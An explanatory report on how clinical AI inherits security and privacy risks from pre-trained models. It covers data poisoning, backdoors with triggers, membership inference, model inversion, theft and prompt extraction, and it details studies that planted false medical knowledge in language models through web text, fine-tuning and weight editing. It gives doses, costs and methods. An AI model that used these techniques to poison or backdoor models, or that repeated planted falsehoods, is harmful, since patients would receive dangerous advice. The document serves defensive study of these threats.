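# Security and privacy risks that clinical AI inherits from pre-trained models

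## How pre-trained models reach clinical systems and what attackers want from them

A pre-trained model is a machine-learning model that one organisation trains on a large general or medical dataset and that others reuse as the starting point for their own tasks. Hospitals and medical software firms adapt such models to read scans, summarise notes and estimate risks. The resulting clinical system is called the downstream model. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that training a large language model from scratch is impractical for most developers, and that privacy rules often push health systems towards open models that can run on a hospital's own machines.

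Reusing a pre-trained model saves money and scarce data, but it makes the safety of a clinical system depend on training that nobody in the hospital observed. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, compare a pre-trained model to an operating system and warn that a flaw in it becomes a single point of failure for every system built on it.

### One model, from download to ward

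A hypothetical hospital wants software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. It has 4,000 labelled scans, too few to train a good image model from scratch. A university group in another country has trained an encoder on several hundred thousand chest X-rays, each paired with the radiologist's report. An encoder is a model that turns an image, text or record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. This encoder produces 768 numbers per scan. Two scans that show similar lungs should have similar embeddings.

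The invented university group does the pre-training, which doesn't require labelled scans. In contrastive learning, a method that Jia and colleagues explain in detail, each training step adjusts the encoder's weights (the numbers that fix what it computes) so that related items get similar embeddings and unrelated items get dissimilar ones. The image system SimCLR treats two randomly altered copies of one picture as related. OpenAI's CLIP does the same with a picture and its caption, and was trained on 400 million such pairs from the internet. The university group copies CLIP, using the radiologist's report as the caption. Pre-training usually takes weeks to months, according to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The group then saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint and posts it on a public repository for others to download.

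The hospital downloads the checkpoint and can adapt it in several ways. The cheapest is linear probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its embeddings. If *h* is the embedding of a scan, the classifier computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of 768 weights, *b* is a single number and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The hospital's 4,000 scans therefore set 769 numbers. The encoder's own weights, perhaps 86 million of them, stay exactly as they arrived.

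Fine-tuning goes further by continuing to train some or all of the pre-trained weights on the hospital's scans. Yang and colleagues consider updating only some of the weights more practical as models grow.

Prompt learning needs the text half of the university's model as well. Without any training, the hospital could write "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" and "a normal chest X-ray", turn both into embeddings, and see which is closer to the embedding of the scan. Jia and colleagues note that a class name alone may do worse than a full sentence. Prompt learning replaces the hand-written wording with a few input vectors in front of the text and trains only those vectors.

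These choices involve a trade-off between inherited flaws and patient privacy. Linear probing and prompt learning leave the encoder's weights unchanged, so all its flaws remain. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may disturb those flaws, although Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which hidden behaviours in language models survived standard safety training. But fine-tuning also lets the hospital's patient data influence millions of weights, whereas linear probing limits that influence to 769. A set of 4,000 scans is a small cohort, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that small hospital cohorts often lead to high memorisation, in which a model retains details of particular training records.

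Once the model is in service, a radiologist opens a scan, the software sends it to a server, and the server returns "pneumonia: 0.87". The radiologist has black-box access to the hospital's system, meaning they can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access means access to the weights, though Yang and colleagues define it more broadly to include the training method and training data. Anyone can download the same checkpoint, which gives them white-box access to all but 769 of the parameters in the linear-probe version.

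### What an attacker wants

Some attackers want a model to produce wrong outputs. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning may degrade the model's outputs in general, or it may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored pneumonia model would read ordinary scans correctly but label every scan with the trigger as healthy.

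Attackers can have ordinary motives. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, mentions patients who want a higher place on a surgical waiting list and clinicians who want to bill for needless treatment. It also cites a US fraud case that did not involve AI, in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 medical professionals, over losses of $1.6 billion.

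Other attackers want to know whose records a model was trained on. In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a patient's record, such as a scan from a data breach, works out whether it was in the model's training data. If the training data came entirely from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals that the patient attended the clinic.

An attacker who doesn't already have a patient's record may want to recover the data in it. Model inversion reconstructs an input or a sensitive attribute from a model's outputs, embeddings or weights. This matters for a hospital that keeps embeddings in a search index and assumes that a list of 768 numbers can't identify a patient.

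Some attackers want the model itself. In model theft, an attacker queries a model to reproduce its function or copies the file that contains its weights. The owner loses an investment, and the thief gains a private copy to use in preparing other attacks.

The US standards institute NIST sorts these attacks in much the same way. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists poisoning and backdoors as violations of integrity, and membership inference, reconstruction and model extraction (its term for theft by query) as compromises of privacy. It lists supply-chain attacks, in which the tampering happens before the model reaches its user, under a separate heading.

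| Attack | Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | Whose data or safety is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Pre-training data, or the hospital's own training scans and labels | Ability to add or change training examples | The patient being treated |
| Backdoor | Training data, or the weights in a checkpoint | Control over some of the data or over the file, and a way to get the trigger into a later input | The patient being treated |
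| Membership inference | Outputs of the downstream model, or the public checkpoint | Black-box access and a copy of the record in question; white-box access can help | Patients in the pre-training data; the hospital's own patients |
| Model inversion | Outputs, stored embeddings or weights | Black-box access, a leaked embedding or white-box access, depending on the method | Patients in the pre-training data; the hospital's own patients; the patient being treated, if the embedding of that patient's scan leaks |
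| Model theft by query | The interface that clinicians or customers use | Black-box access, usually with many queries | The model's owner |
| Model theft by copying | File storage, backups or a vendor's systems | Access to the file | The model's owner; also patients in the training data, because the thief now has white-box access |

The attacks in these rows can affect one another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) collects cases in which one attack helps with another, such as when a stolen copy of a model makes inversion easier. It also cites a study in which a backdoor made the model harder to steal through queries.

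### Three ways to inherit a risk

In the simplest case, the weights already contain a flaw when they are downloaded. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an attacker who plants a trojanised weight file (one containing a backdoor) in a compromised repository. The hospital installs the file itself, so the attacker never needs access to the hospital's network. Ordinary acceptance testing may miss the tampering, since Goh and colleagues note that tampered models can keep their benchmark scores.

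A flaw in one pre-trained model can also spread to many institutions. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a poisoned vendor model reaches a projected 50 to 200 institutions at once. Memorised records can spread the same way without any attacker upstream. If the university's encoder retains traces of the university's patients, every hospital that installs it receives those traces.

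An attacker can also alter a model's weights so that they expose data the hospital adds later. The checkpoint contains none of that data when it arrives and may diagnose pneumonia accurately, so checking it only for wrong diagnoses can miss the tampering. The harm starts when the hospital trains the model on its own patients' data. Wang and Luan report that poisoning can significantly increase a model's vulnerability to membership inference, and the NIST index lists backdoor poisoning of generative models as both a privacy compromise and an integrity violation. To exploit the altered weights, the attacker must still query the downstream model or obtain its weights after the hospital has trained it.

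Even a sound public base model can help an attacker. According to Chang and colleagues, research on privacy attacks commonly assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and holds data from the same distribution as its training set. Those assumptions are generous to the attacker when a hospital designed its model alone, but when the model is built on a public base, the attacker can download the architecture and most of the weights. To copy the whole model, an attacker who has the encoder needs only the last 769 numbers. The attacker can also use the encoder to practise evasion, which means altering a scan at the moment of use so that a sound model misreads it, and this makes evasion easier.

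Keeping the name of its base model secret seems to give a hospital little protection against this. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) presents an attack that reveals which encoder a downstream service uses, then exploits that information to help other attacks on the service. The experiments used image encoders, the kind in the pneumonia example.

### What researchers have studied

Chang and colleagues' survey of the medical literature is the best available, though it dates from 2024. They read 3,162 articles from biomedical journals to see how medicine uses AI, and 101 articles from security and AI venues to see what researchers had attacked or defended. They found roughly 10 to 20 publications a year on the security of medical AI.

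The surveyed studies cover attacks and clinical uses unevenly. Evasion accounts for 43.8% of the studies, and 41.1% concern diagnosis from images. Only 2% concern disease risk prediction, which can determine who gets a bed or a follow-up call, and the survey found no attacks on the confidentiality of such systems. It also found no data-poisoning studies for automated clinical coding or treatment-effect prediction, probably because researchers could not get suitable training data. The survey does include attacks on medical pre-trained models, such as a backdoor in the image-text model MedCLIP and membership inference against the clinical language model ClinicalBERT, but generative models had received little attention from security researchers.

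The survey barely covers model theft. Its main table of attacks has columns for evasion, poisoning, backdoors, membership inference, model inversion, data reconstruction and loss of availability, but none for theft.

The survey's list of attackers has a less obvious gap. It considers patients, clinicians, companies that run models for hospitals, outside organisations such as insurers, and cybercriminals. Researchers usually assume that the company running the model is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may pry into data but won't tamper with the model. A hospital has no grounds for assuming the same of a stranger whose checkpoint it downloads.

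Nearly all of this work took place in laboratories. Hospital data is private, so researchers use public datasets, and ethical concerns keep them from attacking live clinical systems. Chang and colleagues concede that such experiments may not fully capture the risk in actual care. The experiments could overstate the risk, because a laboratory attacker often knows more than a real one would, or understate it, because a real hospital may have weaker controls than experimenters assume.

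### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, neither the research literature nor the press appears to report a case of data poisoning, membership inference, model inversion or model theft against a deployed clinical model. This finding does not cover the AI Incident Database, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI) or MAUDE (the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems), so a case could still be recorded there.

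Researchers who warn about the threat say much the same. Abtahi calls the scenarios in the poisoning study "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". Karolinska Institutet's interview on the study, *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), stresses that it does not claim health systems are under attack now.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. Vassilev and colleagues state that attacks on AI systems in general have worked under real-world conditions. Abtahi estimates, from modelling rather than measurement, that a hospital would commonly need 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning. Membership inference could be even harder to notice, since the attacker's queries may look like any other user's.

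The closest thing to a real case is a lawsuit that OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI answers doctors' clinical questions, filed against a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and malicious inputs to build a "copycat" platform. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), Pathway allegedly posed as a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to gain access, then sent dozens of inputs crafted to make the system reveal how it worked.

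Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that OpenEvidence said it had lost its system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model. A system prompt is neither the model's weights nor a working copy of its function, so even if every allegation were true, this would not be model theft as defined here. NIST lists it separately, as prompt extraction.

No court established the facts. The telehealth company Doximity bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 to pursue the same claims in its existing case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). By then, Doximity had accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to "stifle fair competition" (case history in Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*). The two companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny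 AI legal battle*, 2026).

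## False medical knowledge planted in language models

A language model can give dangerous medical advice without any hidden trigger. It learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, and training adjusts its weights to fit that text whether or not it is true. If enough of the text claims that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a doctor who asks an ordinary question about the vaccine may get the false answer. Unlike a backdoor, a planted falsehood can affect anyone who asks about the topic.

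Attackers can plant false medical knowledge in a language model in three ways. They can publish false text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pre-training. They can add false examples to the much smaller dataset that a hospital or vendor uses for fine-tuning. Or they can directly change the weights of a finished model and post the altered checkpoint for others to download.

### False articles in web text

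Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated planting false medical knowledge in language models through web text used for training in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). They used The Pile, a popular public collection of training text.

Alber and colleagues first measured how much of The Pile's medical content came from sources where a stranger could plant something. In the study's supplement, they class PubMed papers, patents and court opinions as stable, because someone checks them, and web crawls, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News and user-submitted subtitles as vulnerable. The vulnerable sources contain 27.4% of the collection's medical concepts, according to a summary of the study by Amplyfi, a software vendor. That share depends on judgement calls, such as counting Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it. The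 researchers concede that vandalism of less popular Wikipedia articles may escape notice.

The team had GPT-3.5-turbo write false medical articles and substituted these for some of the ordinary training text, without putting anything on the web. The first experiments covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They compared one clean model with six poisoned ones, for which false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on about 31 billion tokens. Later experiments tested much smaller proportions of false text, using vaccine misinformation, and a larger model with 4 billion parameters and about 105 billion training tokens.

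To measure harm, the team had each model continue short sentence openings about a medical concept's risks, symptoms or treatment. People then judged whether hundreds of the resulting passages could hurt a patient. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe this as a blinded clinical review.

The best-known result comes from the lowest dose. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's own sentence: replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The attack used 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. The arithmetic is simple:

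- 100 billion tokens × 0.001% = 1 million tokens
- 1 million tokens ÷ 2,000 articles = 500 tokens per article
- US$5 ÷ 2,000 articles = a quarter of a cent per article

The supplement gives slightly different figures, with an average of 600 tokens per article and a cost of less than US$100 for 50,000 articles, or under a fifth of a cent each.

Press coverage has made these results harder to interpret. The technology site TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose. That is the total error rate, which is different from the 4.8% increase. TechSpot also quotes the paper's estimate that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100. This extrapolation assumes that the share of false tokens stays at 0.001%. However, a page from NYU Langone, the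 lead researcher's institution, gives the impression that the team actually injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The US$5 also covers only writing the text. An attacker still has to get it into a developer's training data, a step that Alber and colleagues assumed would succeed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large web crawl. They then inserted comments into saved copies of such pages. Of these comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed one open project's data-cleaning filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page attempted.

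At that rate, getting 2,000 comments into a training set would take about 1.5 million attempts. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 2,000 of them would also contain far fewer tokens than 2,000 articles. An attacker who published whole websites would face different odds, which the study didn't measure. The filters screen for low-quality text, not false claims. Goh and colleagues say that having experts screen datasets of this size is impractical and prohibitively expensive.

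### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical language models. These included MedQA, which takes its questions from medical licensing exams, and the medical sections of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Benchmarks can miss poisoning partly because they have very few questions on any one topic. MMLU's clinical knowledge section has 272 questions. If poisoning made a model fail five more of them, its score would drop by 1.8 percentage points. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 3 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

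The test format also matters, because in a multiple-choice test a model ranks answers that someone else wrote, while Alber's reviewers found harm in text that the models composed freely. Models this small probably also score little better than guessing on licensing questions, so their scores cannot fall much.

Even a sharp drop in a model's benchmark score is poor evidence of poisoning. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on a false fact about the spleen and another on the true fact, keeping everything else the same. The copy trained on the false fact scored 8.0 points lower on MMLU than the original model, but only 0.2 points lower than the copy trained on the true fact. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than from the false fact.

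Searching a model's answers for the exact planted claim can also fail. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure the researchers were tracking, 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. The medical equivalent would be a model that omits an invented side-effect rate but still describes the vaccine as dangerous.

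### Repairs that did not work

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers. They used retrieval to find relevant abstracts in a library of 23 million from PubMed and add them to the model's input. They also fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers.

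This was a weak test of the first two remedies. The models had not been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, so there was little reason to expect them to follow a warning or make good use of a retrieved abstract. According to the supplement, results may differ for instruction-tuned models, a group that includes all commercial chatbots.

Tian and Rizoiu tested a more direct repair by training the poisoned model on the correct facts, which were the capitals of countries. They checked whether the model preferred the right capital when asked directly and whether it could use that knowledge in a simple decision. In the decision task, a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions.

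After correction, models that had seen false statements in place of true ones preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But when applying the rule, they chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models given the same correction chose it 88.4% of the time. When Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements without removing the true ones, the corrected models still got 82.7% of decisions right. Attacks through the web are more like this second case, because false articles usually appear alongside true ones. The correction experiments used one model and a few runs, and nobody seems to have repeated them with medical facts.

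### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since they could not repair the models, Alber and colleagues built a check on the models' answers. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them. They chose a graph called BIOS, which software had compiled from PubMed, and trimmed it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The supplement illustrates the process with a claim about aspirin:

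1. GPT-4 reads the answer and turns each medical claim into a triplet, such as "aspirin / does not treat / hemorrhagic stroke".
2. A small medical language model converts the terms into embeddings and finds the closest entries in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the check discards looser ones. The aspirin claim matches "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke".
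3. The check looks for the matched triplet in the graph. It isn't there, so the provisional verdict is "false".
4. A separate tool looks for negation. The original claim said "does not treat", so the verdict flips to "true", which is correct.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a figure known as its sensitivity or recall. Its precision was 80.3%, meaning that about four in five of the passages it flagged were in fact harmful. The F1 score combines the two:

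F1 = 2 × (0.803 × 0.919) ÷ (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The check is less practical than these figures suggest. The supplement also reports that 78.1% of its verdicts on passages were correct. The three numbers imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If a hospital's model wrote 1,000 answers and 50 were harmful, the check would catch about 46 of the 50. It would also flag about 530 harmless answers, so few clinicians would keep reading its warnings.

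The graph lookup itself works well, with an F1 of 0.993 on triplets taken directly from the graph, some of which were scrambled to make them false. On triplets that GPT-4 extracted from real passages, F1 was 0.805, and manual extraction raised it only to 0.833. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the mismatch between medical prose and the contents of the graph.

The design also prevents the check from catching some errors. These triplets do not include doses, so a passage that recommends twice the safe amount of a painkiller could pass because the drug does treat pain. The check also cannot detect omissions, such as a missing warning about pregnancy, or determine whether a generally sound treatment is wrong for a particular patient. Because the graph comes from published papers, any false finding that software copied from them would count as true.

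### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker with access to fine-tuning data doesn't need to plant text where a web crawler will collect it. Yang, Jin and colleagues tested this route on commercial and open models in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025). They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive care records, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each note, they produced a sound answer and a harmful answer to three questions: whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe and which tests to order.

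The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, recommended ibuprofen with warfarin (a combination that raises the risk of bleeding) and called for needless scans. They included plausible reasons, which makes such advice harder to spot. The table shows how often four of the models gave each recommendation after fine-tuning on sound answers and after fine-tuning on harmful ones.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine (sound → harmful training) | Recommends the dangerous drug pair | Recommends an ultrasound |
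|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-Llama (13 billion, specialised for medicine) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

The newer GPT-4o was no more resistant to poisoning than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama 2 models. The poisoned models also produced faulty outputs on patient summaries from a different source.

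The share of harmful training data here was far higher than in Alber's study. The benchmark comparison below used models whose fine-tuning data was entirely harmful, and the attack grew stronger as the harmful share rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful. An attacker would need to control much of a hospital's fine-tuning data, or fine-tune a model and offer it to others, which would be hard for an outsider but easy for a dishonest supplier.

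Benchmark scores again showed little sign of the poisoning. Yang, Jin and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three medical tests and found similar scores overall. On MedQA, the version with poisoned drug advice scored 80.2% and the clean version 80.8%. The biggest gap was on PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no research questions about PubMed abstracts. The same poisoned version scored 61.2% on that test and the clean version 67.7%. Chance would not easily explain that gap, but a hospital that had only the poisoned version would have no clean score to compare it with.

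Odd advice also would not necessarily reveal that a model has been poisoned. Before any fine-tuning, models recommended the vaccine for anywhere from 8% of patients (the largest Llama 2) to 100% (GPT-4). A hospital that saw a model advise against vaccination could easily attribute the advice to normal differences between models.

Poisoned fine-tuning left somewhat larger weights in Llama 3.3, which could serve as another warning sign, but again a defender would need a clean version for comparison. Rewording the question reduced the success of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points, but by only about 10 points when the attacker had included reworded questions in the fine-tuning data. When asked to tell sound answers from harmful ones, GPT-4 failed almost completely.

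### Editing a finished model

An attacker can also plant false knowledge by editing a model directly, without using training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

The method treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. When a prompt mentions insulin, earlier layers produce a list of numbers *k*, the key. A grid of weights *W* turns the key into another list, *v* = *Wk*, which steers the model towards "treats high blood sugar". The attacker works out a list *v*′ that would steer it towards "treats low blood sugar" instead, then changes *W* so that the same key produces *v*′, aiming to leave the results for other keys almost unchanged. The altered grid holds about 1.1% of the model's weights.

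Han and colleagues edited language models to plant 1,025 false biomedical statements. After the edits, the false completion became much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the prompt was reworded. The models also drew on the false claims when writing about related matters. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, didn't change. The team also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter Llama 3. The altered model changed its answer to 36% of the questions, though not all of the new answers were necessarily wrong. Planted falsehoods can therefore show up in benchmark results when they target the benchmark's own questions.

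In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Das, Tariq and colleagues made BioGPT, a small biomedical model, name the wrong drugs in answers about breast cancer. Poisoned fine-tuning barely affected their measures of text quality, but weight editing made the text less coherent.

It's also uncertain how long an edit lasts. Han and colleagues argue that false facts would carry over into later fine-tuned versions of a model. But they tested persistence only by checking whether a false fact remained at the end of a conversation, which doesn't change the model's weights as fine-tuning does. Comparing a downloaded model with the developer's signed original would reveal an edited copy, provided the original was sound.

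### Do these results apply to the models clinicians use?

The risk depends on how the false knowledge is planted. The evidence is most direct for fine-tuning, since Yang, Jin and colleagues poisoned GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a commercial fine-tuning service. Both models are old as of late 2026, but nothing in the study suggests that newer ones resist better. Weight editing requires the model file, so it threatens hospitals that download open models far more than clinicians who use a vendor's service, unless someone tampers with the model inside the company.

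The evidence on web poisoning is indirect. No published study appears to have repeated Alber's experiment on a larger or instruction-tuned model, with clinicians judging the harm when 0.001% of training tokens are poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted product preferences and factual errors in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The effects persisted after chat and safety training, but the poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, 100 times the lowest share Alber tested.

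Graf and colleagues tested a dose of 0.001%. They planted a preference for one brand over another in three pairs of brands, including a pair of vaccine makers. The poison made their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favour the planted brand 11.2 percentage points more often, but only 2.3 points of that increase remained after instruction tuning. At higher doses too, larger models generally kept less of the effect after tuning. This suggests that the training behind commercial chatbots removes much of the effect of a small dose, although 1.3 billion parameters is very small for a commercial model.

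It's also unclear whether the share of false tokens in the whole dataset is the right measure. Research on backdoors suggests that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, which would make Alber's estimate for Llama 2 too high. But true text on the same topic makes false claims harder to plant. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training models on mixtures of true and false statements about the same facts. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, and more than 55% of the time when nine tenths were. By this logic, a rumour about an obscure drug would be easier to plant than one about a common vaccine, because there is less true text to outweigh it.

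Many clinical tools also search the medical literature before they answer. Carew, a physician reviewing Alber's study, calls OpenEvidence and DoximityGPT useful supplements to traditional references but remains critical of their answers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 framework for health systems, states that in tools that retrieve documents, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data.

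Alber's 4.8% is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any current commercial model. The finding that benchmarks fail to reveal planted falsehoods is more reliable, because it recurs across different models and routes of attack. Developers who deliberately poison their own models may provide a better test of web poisoning. The open model *Apertus* (2025) was pre-trained on data that included a very small number of harmless false examples, added to test whether their effects would survive the later stages of training.

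## Hidden triggers that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor, unlike a planted falsehood, stays hidden until an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a faint pattern in a scan or an unusual phrase in a clinical note. If a hospital fine-tunes someone else's model on clean local data, a backdoor in it may still work, depending on how the hospital adapts the model and how well the attacker prepared for fine-tuning.

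### Why clean tests miss a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains the model to make two kinds of error small at once. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, give the objective in a form that simplifies to:

minimise Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + Σ *L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an ordinary scan and *y* is its correct label. A scan with the trigger added is *x*′, and *t* is the label the attacker wants for it. In the pneumonia example, *t* would be "healthy" whatever the scan shows. The loss *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the given label, *y* or *t*. The left sum covers clean training scans, and the right sum covers triggered ones.

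Both an attacker and an honest developer train a model to make few errors on ordinary scans. A hospital's test set contains only ordinary scans, so it measures only how well the model does on those. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 scans and finds that it gets 91% right. The result would be the same even if the model classified every scan with the trigger as healthy, because none of the 1,000 contains the trigger. Testing on 10,000 ordinary scans would only give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on ordinary scans.

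The backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Khan and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a medical image-text model, on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The model classified 82.2% of clean scans correctly with a clean prompt and 81.3% with a backdoored one. With the backdoored prompt, it also gave 99.6% of triggered scans the attacker's label. On another X-ray dataset, accuracy fell further, from 58.5% to 47.2%, but a hospital would need a clean version for comparison to notice the drop.

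### How many poisoned documents it takes

An attacker who can't control training may still be able to add documents to the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents it takes to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They trained the others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or twice that ratio.

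The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team tested for this by measuring the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, where a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no clear difference.

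The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so they made up a tiny share of the largest training set:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

This is about a sixth of the lowest dose in Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment. For a model with 600 million parameters, the same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training text.

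It isn't certain why the extra clean text fails to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger dataset. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the poison survive. Training on true articles about a vaccine counteracts a false claim about it, but ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the association.

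Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's commercial service.

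The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour, however. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls (commands that a model sends to other software) in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, however little clean data there was, and success became common from about 1,000. The figure of 250 is for one simple behaviour in pre-training, so a more complicated clinical backdoor might need more.

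### Does the count apply to medical images?

Abtahi extends this claim to medical imaging, stating that about 200 to 400 poisoned images can compromise a convolutional network, a common type of image model, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. In the study's opening scenario, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a set of a million (0.025%), and a radiology model starts missing early lung cancers in some groups of patients.

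The evidence given for image models is thin. Abtahi ran no new experiments, and Souly and colleagues studied only language models. For convolutional networks, Abtahi cites a 2019 paper on BadNets, an early backdoor attack. For vision transformers, a newer type of image model, Abtahi cites a 2018 paper that predates them. A footnote points to ten further references in a supplement, which may offer better support.

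Abtahi's explanation is also incomplete. Training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, which Abtahi considers enough to embed the backdoor. But clean images are repeated just as often, so repetition alone doesn't explain why a hundred times as many of them would fail to weaken the effect.

Mathematical theory does not settle the matter either. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews earlier proofs about how much poison an attack needs. For one class of large convolutional networks, the requirement lies somewhere between a constant, as in Abtahi's rule, and an amount proportional to the size of the training set, as would be expected if clean data dilutes the poison.

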